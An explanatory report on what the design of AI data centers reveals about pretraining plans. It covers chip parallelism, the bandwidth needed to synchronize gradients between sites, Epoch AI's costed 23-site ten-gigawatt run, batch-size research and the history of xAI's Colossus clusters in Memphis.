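# What Single-Site AI Clusters and Links Between Data Centers Reveal About Pretraining Plans

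## Why pretraining needs fast links between chips and other work needs less

In pretraining, a large language model learns from a very large body of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. A single chip would take too long to do the arithmetic, so companies divide it among tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips in data centers, which have to exchange intermediate results throughout. The same data centers also run inference, which uses a trained model to answer users' requests, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts are scored. These jobs occupy many chips too, but far less data has to pass between chips in different buildings or cities.

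Outside observers use this difference to guess at companies' plans. They take a very large number of chips on one network at one site, or unusually fast private links between sites, as a sign that someone will pretrain large models there. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes it as conventional wisdom that large pretraining runs need large contiguous sites, but argues that this is wrong. Judging such claims requires knowing what the chips exchange, how often, and how much delay the work can tolerate.

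### One step of training

Pretraining repeats one step many thousands of times. Before a step begins, every copy of the model holds the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have trillions of them. The step then runs as follows:

1. The system takes a batch of training text and splits it among groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model. Batches are large: Epoch AI puts the maximum for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words).
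2. Each group runs its share of the batch through the model, measures how far the predictions missed the actual text, and works backward through the model's layers to compute a gradient. The gradient is a set of numbers, one per parameter, that says how to adjust the model.
3. The groups combine their gradients, so that every group ends up with the result for the whole batch. Engineers call this operation an all-reduce.
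4. Each group adjusts its parameters with the combined gradient. All the copies are identical again, and the next step can begin.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta ran this loop on about 98,000 GPUs, and each step took about 20 seconds on average (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). They chose to use 10 to 20 copies of the model, each spread over thousands of GPUs.

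The word "synchronous" refers to the wait in the third item of the list. No group can update its parameters until the slowest group has delivered its part of the combined gradient. A single step can involve many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and one late transfer can leave GPUs idle across the whole job. OpenAI's engineers call such jobs a "failure amplifier". As evidence of this fragility, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimated one failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart everything, which left only 44% of the time for training. They raised that share to 80% by letting the healthy copies continue while the broken one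 restarted. Builders of training clusters therefore pay for networks that are predictable as well as fast.

### Which exchanges can leave the rack, the building or the site

In data parallelism, each group of chips gets a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Frontier models are far too large to fit on one chip, so engineers also split each copy across chips, and how they split it determines how close together the chips must be.

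Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip multiplies the incoming data by its slice of the layer's parameters, and the chips must merge their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this in every layer, for every microbatch (the small piece of a batch that a group processes at one time). *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons this traffic cannot travel far. It is hard to run at the same time as other work because it depends on the computation just before it, and it is fast only among chips that share NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. In one current design, NVLink joins the 72 GPUs of a single rack.

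Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which some layers consist of many separate subnetworks and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every such layer. This too works best inside a rack. When NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to a 550-billion-parameter model, its scheduling software did not account for racks and could spread one group of experts over several. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that keeping each group in one rack raised throughput by 20%.

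Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer, so that one group of chips holds the first several layers, another group the next several, and so on. Only the intermediate results at each boundary (the activations) pass between groups, so traffic is light. But chips spend some time idle, because the last stage cannot start until the first microbatch reaches it. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the idle share of time for a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* microbatches as (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*). With eight stages and 56 microbatches, the chips would be idle for a ninth of the time, and better schedules can reduce this nearly to zero.

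Large training runs combine these methods and give the heaviest traffic the fastest links. According to Avraham and colleagues, NVLink moves hundreds of gigabytes per second, while the network between machines moves tens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, ranks the methods from the fastest links to the slowest as tensor parallelism, context parallelism (which splits long texts across chips), pipeline parallelism and data parallelism. Data parallelism comes last even though it moves a great deal of data. Si, Balaji and colleagues explain in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) that chips can usually keep computing during its exchanges, but often have to stop and wait for those of tensor parallelism.

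| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Every layer, every microbatch | One rack |
| Expert parallelism | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Every expert layer, every microbatch | One rack or neighboring machines |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations at stage boundaries | Every microbatch | A building or site; possible between sites |
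| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | Several buildings; between sites if the links are fast enough |

One common variant of data parallelism saves memory by storing only a fraction of the parameters on each chip and collecting the rest just before use. Collecting them adds traffic for every microbatch. Fan and colleagues show how to confine this extra traffic to small groups of chips on fast links, so that only the gradient exchange, which happens once per step, crosses slower links. On a good network, throughput per GPU can fall only slightly as a run grows. When they tripled a run from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs, it fell by only 2%.

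A coherent cluster, meaning chips that one training job can use together, can span several buildings. Meta's cluster has more than 100,000 GPUs, too many for one of its buildings, so Meta joined several nearby buildings into one network fabric. Salpekar and colleagues report that, compared with GPUs in the same rack, the delay between GPUs is 7 times higher across racks, 15 times higher across zones of a building and 30 times higher across buildings. The links between zones or buildings can also carry only about a third of what the chips below them could send. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only the gradients between buildings.

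*CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) examined which parallelism methods can span separate data centers. It ruled out tensor and expert parallelism, whose traffic in every layer is too frequent or too heavy, and kept pipeline and data parallelism. In the paper's analysis, pipeline parallelism was generally the better choice, because its traffic depends on the model's width and not on its total number of parameters. But it is more sensitive to delay. Microbatches cross the long link repeatedly within one step, and in a standard schedule those delays add up. Rearranging the schedule around them cut training time by up to 33.6%. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so the time it adds is easier to estimate.

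### How long the gradients take to travel

Epoch AI splits the time for that exchange into two parts, the delay of the signal and the time needed to push all the data through the link:

**synchronization time ≈ signal delay + (bits per parameter × parameters) / bandwidth**

Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 bits for each number in the gradient. The gradient then comes to 16 trillion bits, or 16 terabits. Ignoring the signal delay for a moment, the time depends only on the link:

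| Bandwidth between sites | Time to send the gradient |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, a business internet connection | 1,600 seconds |
| 800 gigabits per second, one network port on a recent AI server | 20 seconds |
| 16 terabits per second | 1 second |
| 400 terabits per second, or 500 such ports | 0.04 seconds |

If a step took 20 seconds, as Meta's did for a different model, chips connected by the 10-gigabit link would then wait almost 27 minutes for the exchange, so they would be busy about 1% of the time. At 400 terabits per second, the exchange would add 0.2% to the step. The internet connection is too slow for all but small models. Epoch AI estimates that such a connection, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, can synchronize at most about 560 million parameters in a second.

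The formula leaves out a factor that depends on the number of participants. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that when *R* participants combine their gradients, each must receive on average at least 2(*R* − 1)/*R* copies' worth of data, because the gradients have to be summed and the sum returned to everyone. This minimum is one copy for two sites, as in the formula, and approaches two copies as the number of sites grows. In a ring, however, each site can receive about one copy from each of its two neighbors, so a single link still carries about one copy in each direction. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) uses the same lower bound, together with bandwidth and delay, to estimate how long training runs take.

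Distance between sites adds little delay. Light in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes about 10 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 1,600 seconds. The delay is noticeable only on a very fast link, where it would lengthen the 0.04 seconds to 0.05. For data parallelism between a few sites, the main constraint is therefore bandwidth, which a builder can increase by laying more fiber and installing more ports.

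Two methods reduce the share of training time that chips spend waiting on a given link. The first is to start sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still computing those of the earlier ones, as Salpekar and colleagues do at Meta, so that part of the exchange overlaps with computation. The second is to enlarge the batch. More text per step takes longer to compute, but the gradient stays the same size, so synchronization takes a smaller share of the total time. This works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which additional text barely improves the direction of the update.

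Ordinary links between data centers fall well short of what a large run needs. Chen and colleagues cite measurements of 1.4 to 5 gigabits per second and delays of 30 to 100 milliseconds between cloud regions. Specialized equipment for sites up to 40 kilometers apart reaches 200 gigabits per second per port, so reaching 400 terabits per second would take 2,000 ports. In Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), standard data-parallel training ran more than 10 to 20 times slower on chips spread across several data centers than on chips in one. Methods that synchronize less often reduce the traffic by orders of magnitude. With enough fiber, even the standard method can work over long distances. Epoch AI applied the formula to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites and judged it feasible.

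### Inference needs speed inside the rack and little between sites

When a company serves a model, one user's answer does not depend on another's, so the chips never all have to synchronize. The company can place copies of the model wherever it has room and send each request to any of them. *HACO* (2026) documents that Amazon's Bedrock service already routes requests between cloud regions, and *SkyWalker* (2025) describes a system that sends requests from overloaded regions to those with spare capacity. A request often takes seconds or tens of seconds, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay does little harm.

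A single copy of a large model, however, may occupy dozens of GPUs, which exchange data in layer after layer for every token of an answer. According to Si and colleagues, training sends large volumes of data, and the main concern is how much the network can carry. Inference sends small and medium messages, typically a few megabytes when tokens travel to their experts, and the main concern is how quickly each one arrives. Fast links between neighboring chips therefore help inference a great deal. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports tests of a recent DeepSeek model on 8 to 64 GPUs of one 72-GPU rack. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 reduced the number of experts on each GPU from 48 to 6 and, at a medium load, cut the time for one expert layer from 182 microseconds to 103. An operator with no interest in pretraining would buy such racks for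 this reason alone, so fast links inside a rack are very weak evidence of pretraining plans.

Inference can also need a fast network across a whole building. Operators often run its two phases on separate machines: "prefill", in which the model reads the prompt, and "decode", in which it writes the answer. The results of prefill, known as the KV cache, must then move to the decode machine. Engineers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University measured this traffic in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a single eight-GPU machine running one conventional model produced about 60 gigabits of cache per second. At that rate, 512 GPUs would need 3.8 terabits per second, which in practice keeps both phases in one data center.

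Newer designs that store less per token need less bandwidth. One model with a trillion parameters would need only about 170 gigabits per second for the same 512 GPUs. The engineers calculate that even 10,000 GPUs need about 1.8 terabits per second between data centers if operators send only very long prompts to a distant prefill cluster. At the same ratio, 100,000 GPUs would need 18 terabits per second, less than a twentieth of the 400 terabits in the pretraining example. A conventional model split this way at that scale could fill a link of several hundred terabits per second, but keeping prefill and decode in the same building would be much cheaper.

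Rollouts, the attempts at tasks that a model generates during reinforcement learning, resemble inference. Each attempt runs independently, and the system gathers the results afterward. NVIDIA generated the rollouts for Nemotron 3 Ultra with standard inference software on one set of workers while other workers updated the model, and generation usually took longer than the updates. The updates still require exchanging gradients. Epoch AI expects that much of the computing power of a very large future cluster would go to rollouts and to generating training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

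### When a feature of a site counts as evidence

A feature of a data center is evidence of a pretraining plan only if the feature is more likely with such a plan than without one. Pretraining needs a power supply, for example, but having one is not evidence of a pretraining plan because every data center has one.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. It multiplies the observer's starting odds by the frequency of the feature among sites meant for pretraining divided by its frequency among other sites. In an invented example, an observer gives a new site a 50% chance of being meant for pretraining, then learns that it has a feature found in 90% of pretraining sites and 60% of others. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability rises to 60%. A feature found in 80% of pretraining sites and 10% of others has a ratio of 8 and would raise the probability from 50% to 89%. The second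 feature is less common among pretraining sites, but it is much stronger evidence because other sites so rarely have it.

With the same invented numbers, the absence of a weak sign can be informative. If 90% of pretraining sites and 60% of others have a feature, then 10% and 40% lack it, and an observer who finds it missing should lower the probability that the site is meant for pretraining from 50% to 20%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who first thinks that only one site in five is meant for pretraining ends up at 67%, not 89%, after seeing the stronger feature. An observer also can't simply multiply the ratios of features that tend to occur together, such as a huge site and a single network across it, because they are largely the same evidence.

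Nobody has measured these frequencies, and there are too few very large sites to estimate them well, but the engineering still supports a rough ranking. Fast links inside racks have a likelihood ratio close to 1, since inference uses them too. One network for a whole campus is stronger evidence, but it has other explanations. Epoch AI points out that any training method that works across scattered sites also works on a single cluster, but not every method that works on a single cluster works across scattered sites. A builder who does not know what AI will require in the next few years can therefore pay for a single large network in case it is needed. A private link of several hundred terabits per second between distant cities is harder to explain without synchronous training, because inference across sites needs far less bandwidth.

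Even strong evidence about a network directly shows only what the site can do. Contracts, public statements and investment plans may be more direct evidence of what the builder intends, and only accounts of particular training runs or of the site's daily workload can establish what its users actually run. A cluster that can pretrain a frontier model can also be used for its whole service life to answer chatbot requests, and its users can switch it from one to the other without any visible change to the buildings.

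The company that builds a site is also often not the one that uses it. OpenAI trains frontier models on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers and at a site in Abilene, Texas, that the cloud company Oracle equipped. Epoch AI suggests that electricity suppliers hesitate to sign very large contracts with young companies that might go bankrupt, which is probably part of why OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger partners to build for them. A rented site may be designed for its first tenant, or for what the landlord expects later tenants to pay for.

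## A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites, worked out on paper

In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run spread over many sites would require. That is more power than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. Epoch AI deliberately chose a hard case: the run consists only of pretraining, the sites use ordinary data parallelism between them, and the equipment is of kinds that already existed. It calculated how fast the links between sites would have to be and roughly what they would cost.

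### The sites, the model and the batch

Epoch AI chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle for much of the year, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The plant with the most spare power, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Each plant would have a data center nearby, and 4,800 km of fiber would join the data centers in a ring. The owners of these particular plants might well refuse, but the list indicates how much power the region could offer. Together the sites would hold about 51,000 racks with 3.7 million GPUs.

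The imagined model is a mixture of experts that has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4, the largest run at the time. If 30% of the chips' theoretical speed went into useful training arithmetic (a model FLOP utilization of 30%), the run would last about 100 days.

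How often the sites must synchronize depends on the batch size. A gradient computed from a few tokens is a noisy guide to how the model should change, and averaging over more tokens removes some of the noise. At first, doubling the batch therefore halves the number of steps and needs no extra data. Later, the added tokens mostly repeat what the batch already contains. The critical batch size marks the transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a standard formula for the tokens a model needs to reach a given quality:

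**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)**

At the critical batch size, training a model to a given loss takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Doubling the batch size from there would raise this to three times the minimum and cut the number of steps by only a quarter.

Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras trained about 400 models and compared how many tokens different batch sizes needed to reach the same quality. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. As a check, they applied this result to BERT, an older language model trained on 85 billion tokens, and got a critical batch size of 12 million tokens. Engineers who trained BERT had indeed seen no speedup from raising the batch size from 8.4 million tokens to 16.8 million.

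Extending the same relationship to 2,000 trillion tokens gives Epoch AI's batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest dataset had about 550 billion tokens, some 3,600 times fewer. With that batch size, the run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed synchronization to add at most 5%, or about 250 milliseconds per step.

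### How the gradients get around the ring

At the end of each step, every site needs the sum of all 23 gradients. In a ring all-reduce, sites obtain this sum by exchanging data only with their two neighbors:

1. Each site cuts its gradient into 23 pieces. Each piece has a different site as its collection point.
2. For any one piece, the two sites farthest from the collection point, 11 links away in either direction, send their numbers one link toward it. The next site adds its own numbers and passes the subtotal on. After 11 hops, the subtotals from both directions arrive, and the collection point adds its own numbers.
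3. The finished sum travels back out in both directions. After another 11 hops, every site has it.

All 23 pieces move at the same time, so every link is busy in both directions throughout and carries about one copy of the gradient each way.

Traveling halfway around the ring and back covers 4,800 km, which takes 24 milliseconds in fiber. Switching equipment adds less than one millisecond in total. The gradient consists of 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits, or 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits per second in each direction, the time is

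**24 ms + 1.15 petabits / 6 petabits per second = 24 ms + 192 ms ≈ 220 ms**

Each exchange takes 4.6% as long as a 4.8-second step. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, that would add less than five days to the 100-day run.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the data centers could send data that fast, because the racks at the smallest site would have network ports with a combined capacity of 44 petabits per second.

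### What the network costs

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying fiber underground for 4,800 km | $256 million |
| About 120 pairs of fibers | $32 million |
| About 240 switches at each site | $120 million |
| **Whole network** | **about $410 million** |
| Data center construction | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

By Epoch AI's figures, the network would add about half a percent to the cost of construction, but those figures omit some expensive parts. Every 800-gigabit channel needs a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. The network would need about 345,000 of them, which would cost $3.5 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. The figures also exclude the amplifiers that long fibers need, which Epoch AI estimates would cost no more than $4.8 million. If that estimate covers only one pair of fibers, amplifiers for 120 pairs would cost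 almost $600 million. With transceivers and amplifiers included, the network would cost about $4.4 billion. That is more than ten times the original figure, but still 5% of construction costs and less than 2% of construction and chips together.

A fast link therefore costs little compared with the sites it joins, so building even a large one is good evidence that the builder wants the option of synchronous training between sites, but poor evidence that the builder has decided to use it. Suppose that being able to train on all the sites at once would add 10%, or $24 billion, to the value of a $240 billion investment. If the link cost $410 million, it would be worth building even if the chance of using it that way were only 2%. If it cost $4.4 billion, the chance would have to be about 18%.

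The amount of fiber in the ground is an especially weak sign. Digging costs eight times as much as the fiber, so a builder who is already digging has good reason to lay as much as it might ever need. The transceivers and switches on the fiber are more informative, because a builder can add them later and has little reason to buy them early. Permits for a route through several states also add some expense, but mostly they add delay.

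### A smaller batch changes the result

The low overhead depends on the large batch. The imagined cluster processes about 230 million tokens per second. With DeepSeek-V3's maximum batch of 63 million tokens, each step would take 0.27 seconds to compute, or 0.49 seconds with synchronization. The 100-day run would then last about 180 days. More bandwidth could not bring the overhead down to 5%, because the signal delay alone is 9% of such a short step. Only overlapping the exchange with computation could hide that delay.

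A batch that small would be awkward even on a single campus, because it is only 17 tokens per GPU. An intermediate size is more plausible. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula for the batch size that gives the best model from a fixed amount of data. For 2,000 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a batch of about 300 million tokens. But when extended to that much data, the four formulas Schaipp compares give batches from about 45 million to 2.9 billion tokens, so nobody can yet say with confidence what batch size such a run would use.

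The 5% does not include the extra computing time that large batches require. By the formula for critical batch size, a run with 1.1-billion-token batches needs twice the minimum amount of data, and so twice the computing time on a fixed cluster. The last column below combines this extra time with the synchronization delay and compares the total with an ideal run that uses the minimum data and has no such delay.

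| Batch size | Computing time per step | Added by synchronization | Tokens needed, relative to minimum | Total time, relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 80% | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| 300 million | 1.3 s | 17% | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 5% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

By this estimate, the middle batch would reach the same quality soonest, even though its chips wait longer than in the original design. A single campus could synchronize faster and so use smaller batches with less waste. Its advantage over the 23 sites is therefore probably larger than 5%.

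The formula is in dispute. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that it breaks down under a training schedule many developers now use, which keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. In their experiments on models with up to a billion parameters, larger batches needed more data to reach modest quality but less to reach high quality. If this holds for very large models, big batches waste less than the table suggests, which would favor training across sites.

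### Tests on hardware and in simulation

NVIDIA ran a much smaller physical test in 2025. It trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, and then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site throughput, and model FLOP utilization fell from 51% to 49%. To reduce traffic on the long link, the software combined gradients within each data center before sending them. It sent them in chunks while the chips kept computing.

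NVIDIA's account doesn't include the link's bandwidth, so the test shows that the distance is manageable but not how much capacity is needed. The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as light takes to travel through 2,000 km of fiber. If the 23-site ring's delay grew by the same factor, it would rise from 24 to about 50 milliseconds, and synchronization would take about 240 milliseconds, still just within the limit.

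Sites can also use pipeline parallelism, which sends only activations, not gradients, over the long links. Chen and colleagues simulated training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at two sites with each method. When the link carried only 32 gigabits per second, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. Above about 8 terabits per second, the difference was negligible. Delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds hardly mattered. By contrast, they measured their 33.6% saving from better schedules on real chips in a single supercomputer, with software imitating the slow link.

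Li, Golden and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, found that the better choice depends on the model. The researchers, from Meta and Harvard, ran two tests on real GPUs, with the link between groups limited to a sixteenth of what the GPUs could send:

- On 64 GPUs they trained a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 17 billion parameters. Data parallelism across the slow link was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism.
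- On 128 GPUs they trained a 40-billion-parameter mixture of experts. With 128 experts per layer, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster.

Adding experts enlarges the gradients but not the activations. A smaller batch has fewer microbatches, so fewer activations cross the link. When Li and colleagues made the dense model's batch small enough, pipeline parallelism became faster than data parallelism for that model too. They tested a dense model on 100,000 GPUs only in simulation, where pipeline parallelism was up to 6.6% slower.

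The 72-trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, so pipeline parallelism might suit it better than the data parallelism in the original design. Every token's activations would then have to cross each boundary between sites. If the model were as wide as the largest Llama 3, with 16,384 numbers per token, this would take about 60 terabits per second in each direction, whatever the batch size. A model twice as wide would need twice as much, which is still only a few percent of the 6 petabits per second. Links far below a petabit per second therefore don't rule out pretraining across sites. A link of tens of terabits per second is also hard to interpret, because a large inference service split between sites could use that much.

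Pipelines are more easily disrupted, however. In simulations by Li and colleagues, raising the delay from 0.05 to 1 millisecond on a link that lost 0.02% of its packets slowed pipeline parallelism by a factor of 1.93 and data parallelism by a factor of 1.30. Without packet loss, the same change slowed either method by at most 10%. Links between Meta's regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as links inside its buildings. Epoch AI's calculation assumes far less packet loss, with about one retransmission per exchange.

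Special equipment can prevent such losses over moderate distances. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 64 Huawei chips in three data center regions, over 120 km of fiber with a capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. Only pipeline traffic crossed between regions, and the network lost no packets even when the researchers deliberately congested it. Rescheduling the work to hide the delay improved the time per step by about 9%. These results are encouraging for pipelines, but a test on 64 chips provides little evidence about how millions would behave.

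### Why builders prefer one campus and still end up with several

Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single campus if they can get the power. Each link between sites adds a possible point of failure, and splitting a run across sites makes it harder to schedule the work and save the run's state. Each site also needs its own permits, often from different regulators, and its own skilled workers. The developer Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming can grow to 10 gigawatts.

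Ten gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place. John Ketchum, head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. A builder can generate its own electricity, but as of October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

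Several smaller sites can use power that already exists. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid has room for 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduce their consumption for 22 hours a year. Smaller sites are also less risky for utilities, which can more easily find another customer if a tenant leaves. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a single campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a training network spread across the country could reach 2 to 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes this solution as splitting one 10-gigawatt run into ten one-gigawatt blocks.

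According to Li and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 in one building and Llama 4 in several, and grid limits now force it to expand across regions. Google split the training of its Gemini models between data centers. Epoch AI suggests that the advantages of smaller sites may also explain Microsoft's plan for a private network between regions. Epoch AI expects most companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to combine several only for clusters beyond 10 gigawatts.

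Most of these pressures would exist whatever the chips were used for. A company that only served models would wait just as long for a grid connection and might scatter its sites for that reason. If it found several gigawatts of power in one place, it might build a single campus simply because one set of permits is easier to get than 23.

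## Colossus in Memphis: built for training, partly rented to rivals

Elon Musk's AI company xAI first put as many chips as it could on one site in Memphis, Tennessee, and then planned to train models across three sites. xAI was founded in 2023 and makes the Grok models. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026. The data centers, known as Colossus, are an unusually good test of whether a site's layout reveals its purpose, because SpaceX had to describe them in a stock market prospectus and a competitor rented all of the first one less than two years after it opened.

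### From one old factory to three sites

In April 2024 xAI began converting a former Electrolux appliance factory. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says the company brought about 100,000 chips online there in 122 days, and that a new data center of similar size usually takes about two years. The chips were H100s, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and drew about 130 megawatts. Satellite images support this timeline. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 131 days between the first visible construction and the point at which 100,000 chips were running. The Information reported that employees of another data center company flew over the building to photograph it.

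By February 2025 the site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the same chip with more memory. xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", which is the best public evidence that most of the site could work as one cluster. But it doesn't show whether those jobs were pretraining or something easier to distribute, such as rollouts. In July 2025 xAI added about 30,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation.

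That September, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", setting aside Google, which trains across several data centers. But by Epoch AI's count, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 300,000 H100s in June 2025, while Colossus 1 never exceeded 276,000. Colossus 1 was therefore the largest only if its chips shared one network and those at New Carlisle did not, which outsiders could hardly check.

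xAI had already started on a second site. On March 7, 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis, and it set up gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, to power it. According to SpaceX, the first cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 chips and took 91 days. A second, with 110,000 GB300 chips, took 64 days. Both types belong to the Blackwell generation. The 91 days can't have started with the purchase, because Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October 2025, more than seven months later.

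The third site, in Southaven, is also a former warehouse and covers about 810,000 square feet. The energy data firm Cleanview lists it as "MACROHARDRR", and it is probably the building that journalists call Colossus 3. In its prospectus, SpaceX uses "Colossus II" to mean all its data centers in Memphis and Southaven except the original factory.

### Announced capacity and estimated capacity

Early in 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts in a satellite image. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 239 megawatts in January, 490 in April and 946 in June. The site did pass one gigawatt, but months after Musk's announcement. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from late November 2026, is 1,246 megawatts,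 more than at any other AI data center it tracks. The site's computing power equals that of 1.475 million H100s.

SpaceX's formal reports are much closer to the estimates. Its prospectus reports about 1.0 gigawatt for all its sites at the end of March 2026. By the middle of the year it had 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Musk then promised up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That is more than five times what Epoch AI projects for Colossus 1 and 2 combined.

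| Date and sites | Company's figure | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, Colossus 2 | 1 GW (Musk) | 0.24 GW in January, 0.49 GW in April |
| End of March 2026, all sites | 1.0 GW (prospectus) | 0.83 GW in early April |
| Mid-2026, all sites | 1.4 GW (quarterly results) | 1.29 GW |
| End of 2027, all sites | up to 10 GW (Musk) | 1.87 GW projected for early 2027 |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. SpaceX multiplies the number of chips installed by the power each one can draw, and it warns investors that the result does not represent actual consumption or use. Epoch AI usually identifies the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculates how much heat it can remove, and infers how much computing hardware the site can run. When it knows the number and type of chips, it uses those instead, which is more reliable. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,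 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that about 80% of the organization's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 in late November, that means a range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

Colossus 2 offers a check on this method. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues reported 119 chillers there and inferred about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. Nine months later, SpaceX reported 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts. Epoch AI's mid-2026 estimates also closely match SpaceX's figures, but that match is weaker evidence for the method because Epoch AI was by then using SpaceX's prospectus as a source.

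Such estimates, however accurate about power, contain almost no information about networks. Chillers and turbines stand outdoors, but switches are inside the buildings and fiber is usually underground. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center and notes that they "may or may not be networked together". It also cautions that one data center can run many jobs or serve several users. Epoch AI saw no major changes at Colossus 1 between February and mid-June 2026, although the entire site passed from xAI to Anthropic in those months.

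### The plan to train across three campuses

Bloomberg's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026), published on June 12, gives the most detailed account of the network. It reports that Musk's company had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. Engineers ran into delays when they connected Colossus 1 to the other two sites, more than 10 miles away. Aging network equipment made the delays worse, and Colossus 1 had a mix of chip generations while the other sites used mostly Blackwell. SpaceX decided Colossus 1 was worth more as a rental than as a project for its own engineers.

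Ludlow relied on anonymous sources who knew about the decision, and SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. A few days earlier, the Chinese business news site Huxiu had given mixed chips as the reason xAI moved Grok's training to Colossus 2, in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). That makes the part about chips more credible, but only Bloomberg's sources support the account of the link.

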